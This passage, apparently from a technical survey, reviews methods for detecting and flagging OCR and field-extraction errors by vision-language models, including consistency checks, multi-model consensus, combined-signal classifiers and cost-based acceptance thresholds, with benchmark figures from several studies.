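Under this reward, a model scores higher by leaving an unreadable character blank than by guessing it. On one nutrition label, damage hides the second digit of the carbohydrate content, so the correct final answer is "5 .1g", with a space in place of the hidden digit. That answer has a similarity of 1. Qwen2-VL-7B wrote "54.1g", which has a similarity of 0.8. Any other digit in that position would also get 0.8, even if it matched the original label.

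The table gives average scores on the benchmark, where 100 is best.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Trained 7B model, fine-tuning only | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Trained 7B model, with reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

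The model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best competitor, by 23 points and GPT-4o, the comparison the paper emphasizes, by about 28. Reinforcement learning added about six points to the score after fine-tuning. Rewarding only the clear characters lowered the score on unclear ones from 61.3 to 44.2, which suggests that the model needs a direct reward for handling damaged text.

Some of the trained model's lead probably comes from the answer format. GPT-4o reads ordinary documents well but scored only 22.8 on clear characters, lower than on unclear ones. A model that has never been trained to sort characters into classes may lose points even when it reads them correctly. The trained model also had an advantage because its training data and the test both drew on the WildReceipt dataset.

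The scores measure similarity, so they don't show how often a model invents a hidden digit or refuses to read a visible one. Training did little harm to ordinary reading. On the OCRBench benchmark's questions about scene text, documents and fields, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183, and the original scored 181, 181 and 182.

### Illegible or likely to be wrong

KIE-HVQA's criterion is whether the page still shows the character. Lee and colleagues say it measures whether a model recognizes that the visual evidence is gone. Blur-OCR's criterion is whether the particular model's reading is wrong. The two criteria give different results whenever a model correctly infers hidden text from context or misreads clear text.

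| On the page | The model writes | Mark as illegible? | Mark as likely to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "payment", with the "m" blotted out | "payment" | Yes | No |
| An invoice number with one digit blotted out | A wrong digit | Yes | Yes |
| A clearly printed "theme" | "them" | No | Yes |

The language prior can restore "payment" but not the invoice number, because any digit would be equally plausible there. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of Kalai and colleagues' argument, makes a similar distinction for facts recalled from memory. Models can learn regularities such as grammar, but they will inevitably make errors on one-off details that the training data doesn't repeat.

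Someone who wants a searchable archive will usually prefer a model that marks only likely errors, because marks on correctly restored words waste a reviewer's time. For a court exhibit or a scholarly edition, a model that marks every reconstruction may be better. An editor may need to know that a letter was reconstructed even if it is certainly right, and a model that marks only likely errors would leave it unmarked.

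Whether an answer counts as a failure depends on the choice of target. In another question from *Seeing is Believing?*, a label listed 224 mg of sodium, with the middle digit partly covered, and GPT-4o answered "224mg". *Seeing is Believing?* counts this as a failure to recognize damage, but under Guan and colleagues' rules it is a correct reading and needs no tag.

A label for likely error also applies only to the model it was made for. If a developer switches to a stronger VLM that can restore more words, many of the old error labels will be wrong, and the program has to compare the new model's transcriptions with the true text again. Legibility labels remain valid because they describe the image.

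*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) uses context to define what a model should refuse to answer. The study blurs text in scientific figures instead of documents. When the blurred text can't be worked out from the rest of the figure, a truthful model should report that it can't determine the answer. The study also blurs text that a viewer can still work out, such as a legend label recoverable from its colour. GPT-4o proposes the targets, and people confirm or change them. Under the same rule, a model reading an invoice could give a blurred total if it can be calculated from the line items, but should refuse to give a blurred invoice number.

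Neither target has been shown to catch the errors that are hardest to notice. Marking illegible text would not flag the false names that VLMs added to clearly printed lists in the Uruguayan archive. Marking likely errors should flag them in principle, but Blur-OCR's errors come from damaged images of ordinary prose, so a model trained on them may learn to mark blurred words and still leave a confident substitution in clear print unmarked.

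### Synthetic damage and real documents

Researchers use synthetic damage because it gives them both the damaged image and the true text. They can make 100,000 such pages without transcribing any. In a real archive, the passages that most need marking may be ones that nobody can read, so there is no true text to check a guess against. People can still label such passages as illegible, so legibility is easier to study on real documents than the likelihood of error.

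However, real damage is harder for models than digital damage. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested models that convert whole documents into structured text on clean pages, digitally degraded pages and real-world images. FireRed-OCR scored 63.0 on the clean pages, 61.4 on the degraded ones and 40.5 on the real-world images. DeepSeek-OCR-2 scored 20.5, 18.3 and 12.7. The drop on digitally degraded pages was therefore only a small part of the drop on real-world images. The scores do not measure whether models mark their errors, but a model that makes many more mistakes on real images has many more to mark.

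Several problems often occur together in real images. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues, 2026) describes smartphone photographs of printed clinical reports that combine blur, shadows and other noise. Blur-OCR also mixes several kinds of damage, but a program chooses them at random. On a real page the damage can depend on the paper, the ink and the way someone held the phone, and a model may not have been trained on that combination.

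The choice of text matters as much as the damage done to it. Project Gutenberg's books are public, so a VLM may have seen some of them before and could restore blurred words from memory. It couldn't do that with a private letter or a patient's record. Gardella and colleagues point out that many OCR benchmarks consist mainly of clean scans of modern documents, and that better scores may therefore partly reflect a model's use of predictable patterns in language rather than its ability to recover ambiguous text.

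Blur-OCR is good evidence that a VLM can learn to mark many of its errors when the damage resembles what it saw in training. Anyone who wants to rely on the tags in an archive would first have to transcribe a sample of its pages by hand and count the errors the model left unmarked. The Paper Notes summary lists real historical documents as a subject for further testing.

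## Reading the same image again and comparing the results

A user who doesn't have the true text can still have the image read twice and compare the results. A page has one correct transcription and many possible wrong ones, so correct readings should match while errors differ. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Consensus Entropy*, among 210 VLMs on OCRBench, a benchmark of questions about text in images. The user can therefore estimate error from disagreement, provided the readings don't all go wrong in the same way.

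### Several readings by one model

The simplest second reading comes from running the same model again. Greedy decoding would usually repeat the first answer, so the program samples instead, choosing each token at random according to its probability. It can then score how well the main reading y agrees with k samples yᵢ, character by character:

agreement = (1/k) · Σᵢ [1 − ED(y, yᵢ) / max(|y|, |yᵢ|)]

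ED is the edit distance and |y| is the length of y. Yao and colleagues used this kind of score when they compared self-consistency with probes.

Suppose the main reading of a road sign is "Max speed 50 km/h", and two of five samples have "60" instead. The samples' average similarity to the main reading is 0.98 for the whole line and 0.8 for the number alone, but only three of the five (0.6) match the number exactly. Exact comparison is therefore safer than average similarity for a single field. In a long transcription, one wrong digit barely changes the average, so it helps to mark where the readings differ.

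Many methods for text-only questions group the samples by meaning before measuring disagreement, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. This works poorly for OCR. "Max speed 50 km/h" and "Max speed 60 km/h" are close in wording and subject, so a measure of meaning may rate them as similar, but a driver who follows the wrong one could be fined. Grouping by meaning could also count a faithful copy of a misspelling and a silent correction of it as the same answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend using edit distance where every character matters and comparing meaning for other questions.

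Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, used repeated readings to select training data for a recognizer of medieval English court rolls. A script sent each group of about ten lines to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, along with a rough transcription by an older recognizer. It flagged a line if the two outputs differed by more than about 5% of their characters, or if both differed greatly from the older transcription. With a 5% threshold, the two readings of a 60-character line could differ by three characters without being flagged, which is enough to change a surname. The new recognizer, trained only on unflagged lines, had a character error rate of 5.25%, but this doesn't measure how many errors the flags caught.

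Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial VLMs could identify which way the symbols on eye charts pointed, a visual task without words. Gemini's fast mode was 96% consistent with itself but only 43% accurate. Repeated errors are also common on invoices. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement among five samples was a poor way to tell correct fields from incorrect ones.

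Taking a majority vote among samples doesn't necessarily improve the reading either. On OCRBench, Zhang and colleagues' models averaged 852 points out of 1,000 with one greedy reading and 828 with a vote over three samples.

### Small changes to the image

A model that repeats an error on one image may read a slightly shifted copy differently, because the encoder's patches then fall on different parts of the letters. The Geometric Risk Controller, by Gong, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausibility to Verifiability*, uses such changes to decide whether to accept a reading of a word cropped from a photograph:

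1. The program makes five views, consisting of the original crop and four copies with small random shifts, changes of scale or changes to the crop. The model reads each one with the same prompt and greedy decoding.
2. The program standardizes spacing and, where the task allows it, capital letters.
3. From the size of the marks, it estimates the largest number of characters that could fit in the image and discards any longer output. At least three readings must remain.
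4. The most common remaining reading becomes the candidate. If there is a tie, the program rejects the image.
5. The program accepts the candidate s if enough readings match it exactly and the others are close to it.

The last step uses two quantities, calculated over the n remaining readings:

q = (number of readings identical to s) / n

Δ = (1/n) · Σᵢ d(yᵢ, s)

Here d is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The rule accepts s if q is at least τ and Δ is at most 0.4. Gong and colleagues tested τ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With at most five readings, a τ of 0.9 requires all of them to agree, and 0.5 requires at least half to agree. At 0.1, only the other conditions can reject s, because the most common reading always has a share of at least 0.2.

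Suppose a sign reads "GATE 50". Three views give "GATE 50", one gives "GATE 60", and a fifth continues into an invented sentence. The length check removes the fifth reading. For the remaining four, q is 0.75 and Δ is 0.04, so the program accepts "GATE 50" at the middle setting and rejects it at the strictest.

The table compares this method, at its middle setting, with a threshold on average token probability, using the cropped words of IIIT5K. An extreme error is a reading with a CER of at least 200%, usually because the model kept writing after the visible text ended. The last column gives rates per 1,000 readings, so 19.6 means about 2%.

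| Model | Check | Readings accepted | Mean CER | Extreme errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | None | 100% | 110.5% | 33.7 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | Token probability | 90.0% | 30.9% | 19.6 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | Five views | 89.5% | 8.4% | 0.3 |
| Gemma3 | None | 100% | 7.4% | 3.7 |
| Gemma3 | Token probability | 95.8% | 7.6% | 2.2 |
| Gemma3 | Five views | 94.9% | 3.7% | 0.0 |
| GLM-OCR | None | 100% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
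| GLM-OCR | Token probability | 94.8% | 4.4% | 2.2 |
| GLM-OCR | Five views | 95.7% | 4.0% | 0.7 |

The controller nearly eliminated extreme errors but lost 4% to 11% of the readings. The length check and the agreement rule each helped on their own, and combining them worked best. Requiring all views to agree lowered coverage to 67.7% for LLaVA-Phi3 and 90.5% for GLM-OCR.

A single misread digit never counts as an extreme error, so mean CER is a better guide to ordinary mistakes. The controller's mean CER was only slightly better than token probability's for GLM-OCR, the only one of the three models built for OCR. The controller also accepted some wrong readings because they stayed the same across views. For LLaVA-Phi3, about one accepted reading in 100 still had a CER of 100% or more. The tests cover only words and short crops, and the method would need a way to align lines across views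 before it could work on a full page.

### Removing the image

A blank image allows another comparison. If a model gives the same answer with the same confidence when a black rectangle replaces the document, the answer probably didn't come from the document. (Image gain applies this idea to single tokens.)

Models often answer questions about an image even when the image is blank or missing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 73% of questions about images when it was given a black image instead. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) offered five VLMs an explicit "unknown" option, and they almost never chose it when they had no image. Yet in *To See or To Please* (2026), probes on the hidden states of nine models distinguished blank images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy for every model.

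The same failure occurs in transcription. Li and colleagues report that a software bug left blank pages out of the training data for olmOCR 2, which then invented text on blank pages. Fixing the bug and retraining the model didn't change its benchmark scores, so the scores hadn't reflected the problem.

A model that answers a question about a blank image may still use real ones. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received a different image of a similar kind, it changed its answer 87% of the time and declined to answer only 1% of the time. A useful test therefore checks whether the model's answer or confidence changes when the image does, rather than whether it answers at all.

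Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained a probe to be less confident without the image. For each training question that the VLM answered correctly, they added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, γ − (p_real − p_blank))

The two p's are the probe's confidence with the real and the black image, and γ is the smallest acceptable difference. Across five VLMs, average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for a similar probe trained without black images. ECE fell from 0.093 to 0.071. Once trained, the probe needs only the real image, but it requires access to the model's hidden states. The test questions covered photographs, medical images, charts and college subjects, but not transcription.

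Other results are less encouraging. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), the confidence scores from trained probes did not fall significantly when the researchers replaced the images in medical questions. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that two detectors of errors in image captions worked well on some older VLMs even when the image was blank, so such a detector can predict errors without checking the caption against the picture.

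For OCR, blanking the image can reveal text that a model supplied from memory or from its language prior, but not a 3 misread as an 8, because that error occurs only when the digit is visible.

### Several models and Consensus Entropy

Different models should repeat each other's errors less often than samples from one model do. Consensus Entropy measures the disagreement among their outputs, without needing token probabilities or hidden states. For models i and j, Zhang and colleagues calculate

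Eᵢⱼ = −Σₖ pᵢⱼ(k) · log pᵢⱼ(k)

where pᵢⱼ(k) is a probability derived from the similarity of the two outputs at position k. They average this over the other models to get a score for each model, and then over all n models:

Ēᵢ = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ Eᵢⱼ, for all j ≠ i

δ = (1/n) · Σᵢ Ēᵢ

When δ is low, the outputs agree, so the program aligns them and chooses the token with the most support at each position, giving more weight to models with a low Ēᵢ. If δ exceeds a threshold, typically about 0.5, a stronger VLM receives the image and all the earlier outputs and writes the final version.

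On OCRBench, the program sent 7.3% of the inputs to the stronger VLM and raised the average score from 852 to 907. Most of the gain came from combining the outputs, which alone raised the score to 902. The share of inputs sent to the stronger VLM depends heavily on the material. On the harder OCRBench v2, it was 66% to 71%, even with a more permissive threshold of 0.6.

The error detection test used 1,000 PDF pages that people had scored from mostly incorrect to perfect. One method asked a VLM to judge a transcription. The other had the same VLM read the page itself and measured how far its reading differed from the transcription. With Qwen2-VL-7B, comparing readings raised the overall F1 score from 36.1 to 51.3, a relative gain of 42.1%. The gains were smaller with Qwen2-VL-72B (28.1%) and GPT-4o (20%).

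Consensus Entropy's advantage came from bad pages. On the worst ones, its F1 scores were 65 to 70, compared with 48 to 55 for the judge. On nearly perfect pages, the judge did better with both GPT-4o (72.1 against 57.3) and Qwen2-VL-72B (72.3 against 66.1). Consensus Entropy is therefore less suited to confirming that a good transcription has no errors.

### A traditional engine as the second reader

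A traditional OCR engine differs more from a VLM than another VLM does. On a clean scan, Tesseract would probably keep the typo "theme", so comparing the two outputs would reveal that a VLM had changed it to "them". Karamolegkou and colleagues also found that only VLMs repeated text endlessly, inserted stray formatting codes or wrote characters from the wrong script. All five VLMs occasionally wrote Latin letters in Arabic lines, while Kraken and Tesseract never did.

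But the engine has to read the page reasonably well. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared Tesseract with Amazon's Textract on 400,000 scanned pages that have no correct transcriptions. On handwritten pages, the two outputs shared only 9% of their words. A reviewer would have to check nearly everything, and the comparison wouldn't show which output was better.

The second reader must also work without the first reader's output. In one of Isom's court rolls, the recognizer misread the surname Brome as "Grome". The VLM received that text with the image and kept "Grome", so comparing the two versions would not have revealed the error. Only a later step dedicated to names corrected it.

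### Three readings of an account number

Suppose an invoice gives the account number 40317285, and three systems read it. The table shows the average edit distance between pairs of readings, divided by eight (the number of digits), and the account number formed from the most common digit at each position.

| Readings | Disagreement | Most common digits |
|---|---|---|
| 40317285, 40377285, 40317265 | 0.17 | 40317285 (right) |
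| 40317285, 40377285, 40377285 | 0.08 | 40377285 (wrong) |
| 40377285, 40377285, 40377285 | 0 | 40377285 (wrong) |

In the first row, two of the three systems make errors in different places, so the vote recovers the correct number. In the second, two systems make the same error and outvote the correct reading, but the disagreement is lower than in the first row. With a threshold of 0.1, the program would send the first number to a person and accept the second. If all three systems make the same error, no disagreement threshold will flag it.

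### How often systems share an error

Even a modest overlap in errors greatly reduces the value of agreement. Suppose each of two systems misreads 2% of digits. If their errors are independent and all nine wrong digits are equally likely, both systems write the same wrong digit about once in 22,500 digits. If the second system repeats 30% of the first one's errors, they write the same wrong digit six times in 1,000. Agreement would still be some evidence of a correct reading, but about 135 times weaker than if the errors were independent.

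Few studies measure how often different VLMs make the same misreading, and a shared misreading can escape later checks. *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026), a study of Manchu documents, uses a period dictionary only to settle disagreements between transcriptions from independently trained models. A misreading shared by all the models would never be checked against the dictionary.

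Other tasks provide more evidence of shared errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined the answers of 17 VLMs, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family, by vote on general questions about photographs. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right 79% of the time, but the vote was always wrong because related models outvoted it. Grok and Gemini come from different companies, but in the eye-chart test the errors of both tended towards "right".

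On text-only questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. If this holds for reading text in images, agreement between VLMs will become weaker evidence that a reading is correct as the models improve. VLMs with different names can also share components. LightOnOCR's decoder, for example, started out as a Qwen model.

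Whether models share an error probably depends on its cause. Several tools changed "theme" to "them" because their language priors favour the same word. In the Uruguayan archive, VLMs invented different words for regions with no readable text, so comparing their outputs would reveal the problem. Language priors are little help in predicting the digits of an account number, so a shared misreading there is more likely to come from the marks themselves, such as a smudge that makes a 3 look like an 8.

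### Costs and what a user can do

Processing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of readings. The Geometric Risk Controller's five views took 4.5 times as long as one reading, and seven views took 6.3 times as long without improving the results. Adding a reading by a traditional engine takes much less time. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), Tesseract took under 0.1 seconds per image and a VLM about two seconds on a high-end graphics processor. Computing the edit distance between two outputs of about 1,000 characters takes a fraction of a millisecond, so most of the remaining time is spent by people checking the differences.

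A user without special tools can photograph the document again, crop closely around the important text and ask for an exact copy in a new chat. In the same chat, the model still has its first answer and may repeat it. An app from another company gives a better second reading, and the text-copying function on many phones may be better still if it uses traditional OCR. Pasting in the first reading and asking whether it is correct makes the second reading less independent.

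Any difference between the two apps' readings shows the user where to look on the page. If both give the same account number, it is still worth checking the number against the document digit by digit before making a payment. Covering the number and asking for it again shows whether the app's reading depends on the printed digits.

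## Combining checks into an error estimate and an acceptance rule

A program can check an extracted value in several ways. It can compare two readings, look for the value on the page, measure how sharp the print is there, and test whether the amounts add up. A classifier trained on past results can use these checks to estimate the chance that the value is right. The program then accepts the value if the estimate is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. In tests on invoices and forms, such combinations of checks separated right values from wrong ones much better than the VLM's own signals did. However, they need labelled examples and often become less reliable on new kinds of documents.

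### One total on an invoice

Suppose an invoice lists a net amount of 1,041.67, tax of 208.33 and a total of 1,250.00. A VLM could get the total wrong by misreading a digit and returning 1,280.00, or by copying the net amount instead. In September 2026, Jin and colleagues, who work at the Singapore bank OCBC, described a complete system for such fields. It would process the total as follows:

1. A VLM receives the page image and a list of fields, and returns a value and a stated confidence for each.
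2. An OCR engine reads every word on the page and records its position. A program searches these words for the extracted value, treating "1,250.00" and "1250" as the same amount. A value that appears nowhere is probably wrong, and one that appears several times may have come from the wrong place.
3. The program measures where the value lies relative to a nearby label, such as "Total", in units of the label's height. It compares this position with that of the same field in past documents with similar layouts.
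4. It measures the contrast, letter height and sharpness of the image around the value. For sharpness, it calculates how abruptly the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, which happens less in a blurred image.
5. It counts the differences between the VLM's value and the OCR engine's text at that position.
6. It checks that the value has a valid format and that the net amount and tax add up to the total. For an international bank account number (IBAN), it can also test the check digits.
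7. A second VLM extracts the same field, and the program records whether the two agree.
8. A classifier combines 34 measurements from these steps into a probability that the value is right.
9. The system accepts the value if this probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise a person reviews it.

The table shows what some of the checks would find for three possible values. It assumes that the OCR engine reads the page correctly and that the VLM gets the net amount and tax right.

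| Check | 1,250.00 (right) | 1,280.00 (misread digit) | 1,041.67 (net amount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the value in the OCR text? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it where totals usually appear? | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Is it a valid amount? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do net amount and tax add up to it? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the second VLM agree? | Probably | Probably not | Perhaps |

If a smudge made the OCR engine read 1,280.00 too, the wrong total would appear to be on the page and in the right place, but the arithmetic check would still fail. If the VLM also misread the net amount as 1,071.67, the sum would hold. This is why Lonkar recommends reporting arithmetic checks separately from the evidence on the page. A failed sum doesn't prove a misreading either, because the invoice itself may contain a mistake or include a fee or discount that the check leaves out.

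The classifier in step 8 learns how much each check should count. Jin and colleagues used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To train it, they needed extracted fields that they could mark as right or wrong. The program can also show which measurements lowered a field's score, such as an unusual position, so the reviewer knows what to look at first.

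### How much the combination adds

*Beyond Logprobs* introduced a similar system called ExtractConf in June 2026. Both of its readings come from GPT-4o. When prompted for the value of each field, the model tends to invent values for absent or ambiguous fields. When prompted to list what the document contains, it tends to miss inconspicuous fields. ExtractConf combines 40 measurements from the two readings, an OCR engine and the image.

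The table compares its AUROC on DocILE invoices with those of simpler signals. The first three signals need no training.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier using positions on the page | 0.814 |
| Classifier using agreement between the two readings | 0.828 |
| Classifier using token probabilities and entropy | 0.880 |
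| Classifier using OCR signals | 0.896 |
| All signals except those from the second reading | 0.911 |
| All signals | 0.928 |

Much of the improvement came from training. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.705, but a classifier given 14 statistics about the tokens' probabilities and entropy, including the minimum probability, reached 0.880. (All the trained classifiers also received the type of field, such as date or amount.)

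OCR signals did even better without using any of the model's probabilities, which is useful now that several commercial APIs no longer return them. *Beyond Logprobs* argues that a model can confidently transcribe a badly printed passage, but it goes too far in concluding that documents rather than models cause extraction errors. The two most influential measurements compared the OCR text with the extracted value, so they may reflect disagreement between the OCR system and the model as much as poor print.

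The test set had only 267 fields, about 71 of them wrong, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02. The 0.016 lead of OCR signals over the trained token probabilities could therefore be due to chance, but their lead over the untrained signals is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one may make errors that are harder to detect.

The paper reports 99.1% accuracy when ExtractConf accepts 80% of the fields, which is impossible for this test set. 80% of the set is 214 fields, but only about 196 fields in the whole set were correct, so at most 92% of the accepted fields could be correct. The abstract gives the same 99.1% for the fields in the top confidence band, which is more plausible.

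In the larger OCBC study, Jin and colleagues tested two VLMs, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on real invoices from DocILE, synthetic invoices from FATURA and advertising order forms from VRDU. The table gives AUROC and the share of fields each method accepted while keeping errors to at most 10% of those accepted. Where a cell has two values, the first is for Qwen and the second for Gemini.

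| Documents | Signal | AUROC | Fields accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | Agreement among five samples | 0.728 / 0.660 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| DocILE | Stated confidence | 0.736 / 0.702 | 1.6% / 0.1% |
| DocILE | Combined score | 0.911 / 0.908 | 39.3% / 42.6% |
| DocILE | Combined score, both VLMs | 0.915 | 49.4% |
| FATURA | Agreement among five samples | 0.605 / 0.544 | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| FATURA | Stated confidence | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.1% / 7.0% |
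| FATURA | Combined score | 0.990 / 0.996 | 66.3% / 70.5% |
| FATURA | Combined score, both VLMs | 0.997 | 72.3% |
| VRDU | Agreement among five samples | 0.629 / 0.560 | 0.4% / 0.3% |
| VRDU | Stated confidence | 0.597 / 0.550 | 2.9% / 0.1% |
| VRDU | Combined score | 0.921 / 0.934 | 60.5% / 66.9% |
| VRDU | Combined score, both VLMs | 0.928 | 70.8% |

The VLMs' own signals had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74, while the combined score's AUROC was above 0.90 on every dataset. With both VLMs, the system accepted 49% to 72% of the fields, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% for stated confidence. When the two VLMs disagreed, the system kept the value with the higher combined score instead of rejecting the field. The study did not test token probabilities.

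Stated confidence allowed so few fields to be accepted partly because the VLMs made so many errors. On DocILE, Gemini got only 53.8% of the fields right. To keep errors to 10%, at least 90% of the accepted fields must be correct, but many wrong values had a stated confidence above 90%. Gemini's low accuracy also limits the combined score. Even a perfect ordering of its fields could accept only about 60% of them at a 10% error rate, so the combined score's 42.6% should be compared with that maximum rather than with 100%.

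A 10% error limit is loose for payments. Out of 1,000 DocILE fields, the system with both VLMs would accept 494, and up to 49 of those could be wrong. At a 5% limit, it accepted 28.1% of fields on DocILE, 68.4% on FATURA and 41.3% on VRDU. Jin and colleagues report no stricter limit, although they describe a single wrongly approved value as a critical error.

### Misread text and the wrong text

Jin and colleagues give four examples of confident errors that their system caught. In one, Gemini returned 08/06/2020 as the issue date of an order confirmation, with a confidence of 99.5%. That was the print date in the footer, and the issue date was 07/21/2020. The combined score was 0.083 for Gemini's date and 0.943 for the correct date, which Qwen had extracted.

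In another example, Gemini returned GMMB Inc, the company that sent a payment, instead of the customer who was billed. The other two errors were a vendor's name with a radio station's call sign attached and an employee's name in place of a company's. In all four, the VLM seems to have copied the characters correctly but chosen the wrong text, or too much of it.

Position is a good check on this kind of error, which may explain why layout measurements had the most influence on the score (49%), ahead of legibility and OCR measurements (39%). The format and arithmetic rules added little. The errors had valid formats, and these documents had no account numbers with check digits.

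The study doesn't separately report how well the system detects a misread digit in the right field, because its AUROC above 0.90 covers both kinds of error. A misread account number would usually be in its normal place, so the OCR comparison and the second VLM would have to catch it, and they would miss it if they made the same mistake.

### New types of document

A score based on past layouts has less evidence behind it when a new supplier sends its first invoice. Jin and colleagues' system then uses where the field appears across all documents, which is a weak guide to one unfamiliar page. They consider this a mild limitation because most of a bank's documents follow recurring templates, and the system adds each new document to the collection for later comparison.

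Harikrishnan P M and colleagues tested a system called VERDICT on this problem in October 2026. It leaves the extractor, Gemini 3 Flash, unchanged. A small open-weight VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives the page and the extracted values and draws a box around each value on the page. A classifier then estimates the probability that each value is right and the probability that its location is right.

A model can read the total correctly but draw the box around another amount. A reviewer who looks only at the box may then reject a correct value, and an auditor would have the wrong evidence on file. VERDICT counts a location as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 40% of the area they cover together.

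The researchers trained the classifier on invoices and other business documents. They tested it on new documents of the same kinds, on Form-NLU's notices about large shareholdings, and on registration forms for foreign agents from VRDU. The table gives results for the version of Qwen they had fine-tuned to locate values.

| Measure | Familiar types | Form-NLU | VRDU registration forms |
|---|---|---|---|
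| AUROC, value | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, location | 0.867 | 0.636 | 0.739 |
| Values accepted at a threshold of 0.80 | 52% | 45% | 23% |
| Errors among accepted values | 7.3% | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| Locations accepted at a threshold of 0.80 | 77% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors among accepted locations | 5.9% | 32.2% | 22.5% |

Suppose a company chose a threshold of 0.80 because about 6% of accepted locations were wrong on its usual documents. At the same threshold, 32% would have been wrong on the shareholding notices, and nothing in the scores would have indicated the higher error rate.

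Part of the loss came from the VLM's hidden states, the internal numbers that probes use. They helped on familiar documents, but location confidence was better without them on both new types. A simpler classifier that used token probabilities and agreement with OCR had AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.765 on the new types. OCR agreement probably transfers better because a mismatch between a value and the printed text means much the same on any form. In a similar test, ExtractConf, trained on invoices, still had an AUROC of 0.858 on receipts, but its probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.237. Reducing this to 0.025 required labelled receipts.

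Labels also restored much of the usefulness of VERDICT's location confidence. Further training on 117 labelled fields from ten Form-NLU documents raised its AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905. On VRDU, 124 fields from 50 documents raised it from 0.675 to 0.829. Labelling that many fields would take one person perhaps a day.

Value confidence improved less consistently, rising from 0.605 to 0.799 on Form-NLU but falling from 0.841 to 0.745 on VRDU. Even with 358 labelled fields, it reached only 0.769 on VRDU. The extractor got 86% of the VRDU values right, so 124 fields would contain only about 17 wrong ones, which may be too few for the classifier to learn from. A company with a fairly accurate extractor could easily have the same problem.

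### Why an AUROC of 0.980 can be useless

VERDICT had its highest AUROC in one of its least useful versions, which used Qwen before fine-tuning. Qwen located only 1.9% of the Form-NLU fields correctly. The classifier rightly gave nearly all the locations a low probability and ranked most of the few correct ones above the others, so its AUROC (0.980) and ECE (0.006) were both close to perfect.

At a threshold of 0.50, though, it accepted only about 60 of the 6,229 fields (1%), and more than a third of those were wrong. At 0.80 it accepted almost none. The fine-tuned version had an AUROC of only 0.636, but at 0.50 it accepted 77% of the fields, and 68% of those were right.

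Harikrishnan P M and colleagues call this a base-rate trap. When almost every output is wrong, a classifier can be well calibrated just by predicting failure, and AUROC does not measure how many outputs are worth accepting. They therefore always report the accuracy of the accepted fields together with coverage.

The accuracy of accepted outputs also matters when coverage is high, as it was in the test of five shifted views. *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* reports that only 76.7% of the LLaVA-Phi3 readings accepted in that test were completely right, compared with 13.2% of the rejected ones.

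### A threshold based on costs

If the probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold can follow from the costs of errors and reviews. Lonkar derives the rule for a field that has a probability q of being right. Accepting an error costs L, a review costs c, and the field has a probability r of still being wrong after review. The expected cost is (1 − q)L for accepting the field and c + rL for reviewing it, so review is cheaper when

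q < 1 − r − c / L

Suppose a review costs £1 and reviewers leave 1% of fields wrong. The threshold is then 0.985 for a payment total where an error costs £200, and 0.79 for a product description where an error costs £5. A single threshold for the whole invoice would send too many descriptions or too few totals to review.

The rule depends on q being accurate for the documents it is applied to. After the shift to Form-NLU, the stated probabilities no longer matched the share of fields that were correct, so a threshold based on them would also have been wrong.

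### Certifying a threshold

A company may prefer to limit the error rate among accepted fields directly. It can label a calibration set, try a threshold and count the errors among the accepted fields, but a low count could be luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a statistical test. A threshold passes only if such a low count would be unlikely with a true error rate above the limit.

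Suppose a threshold accepts n calibration fields and k of them are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly at the limit α, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be

p = Σ C(n, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i fields from n. The threshold passes if p is at most δ, the risk of a false certificate that the company will accept.

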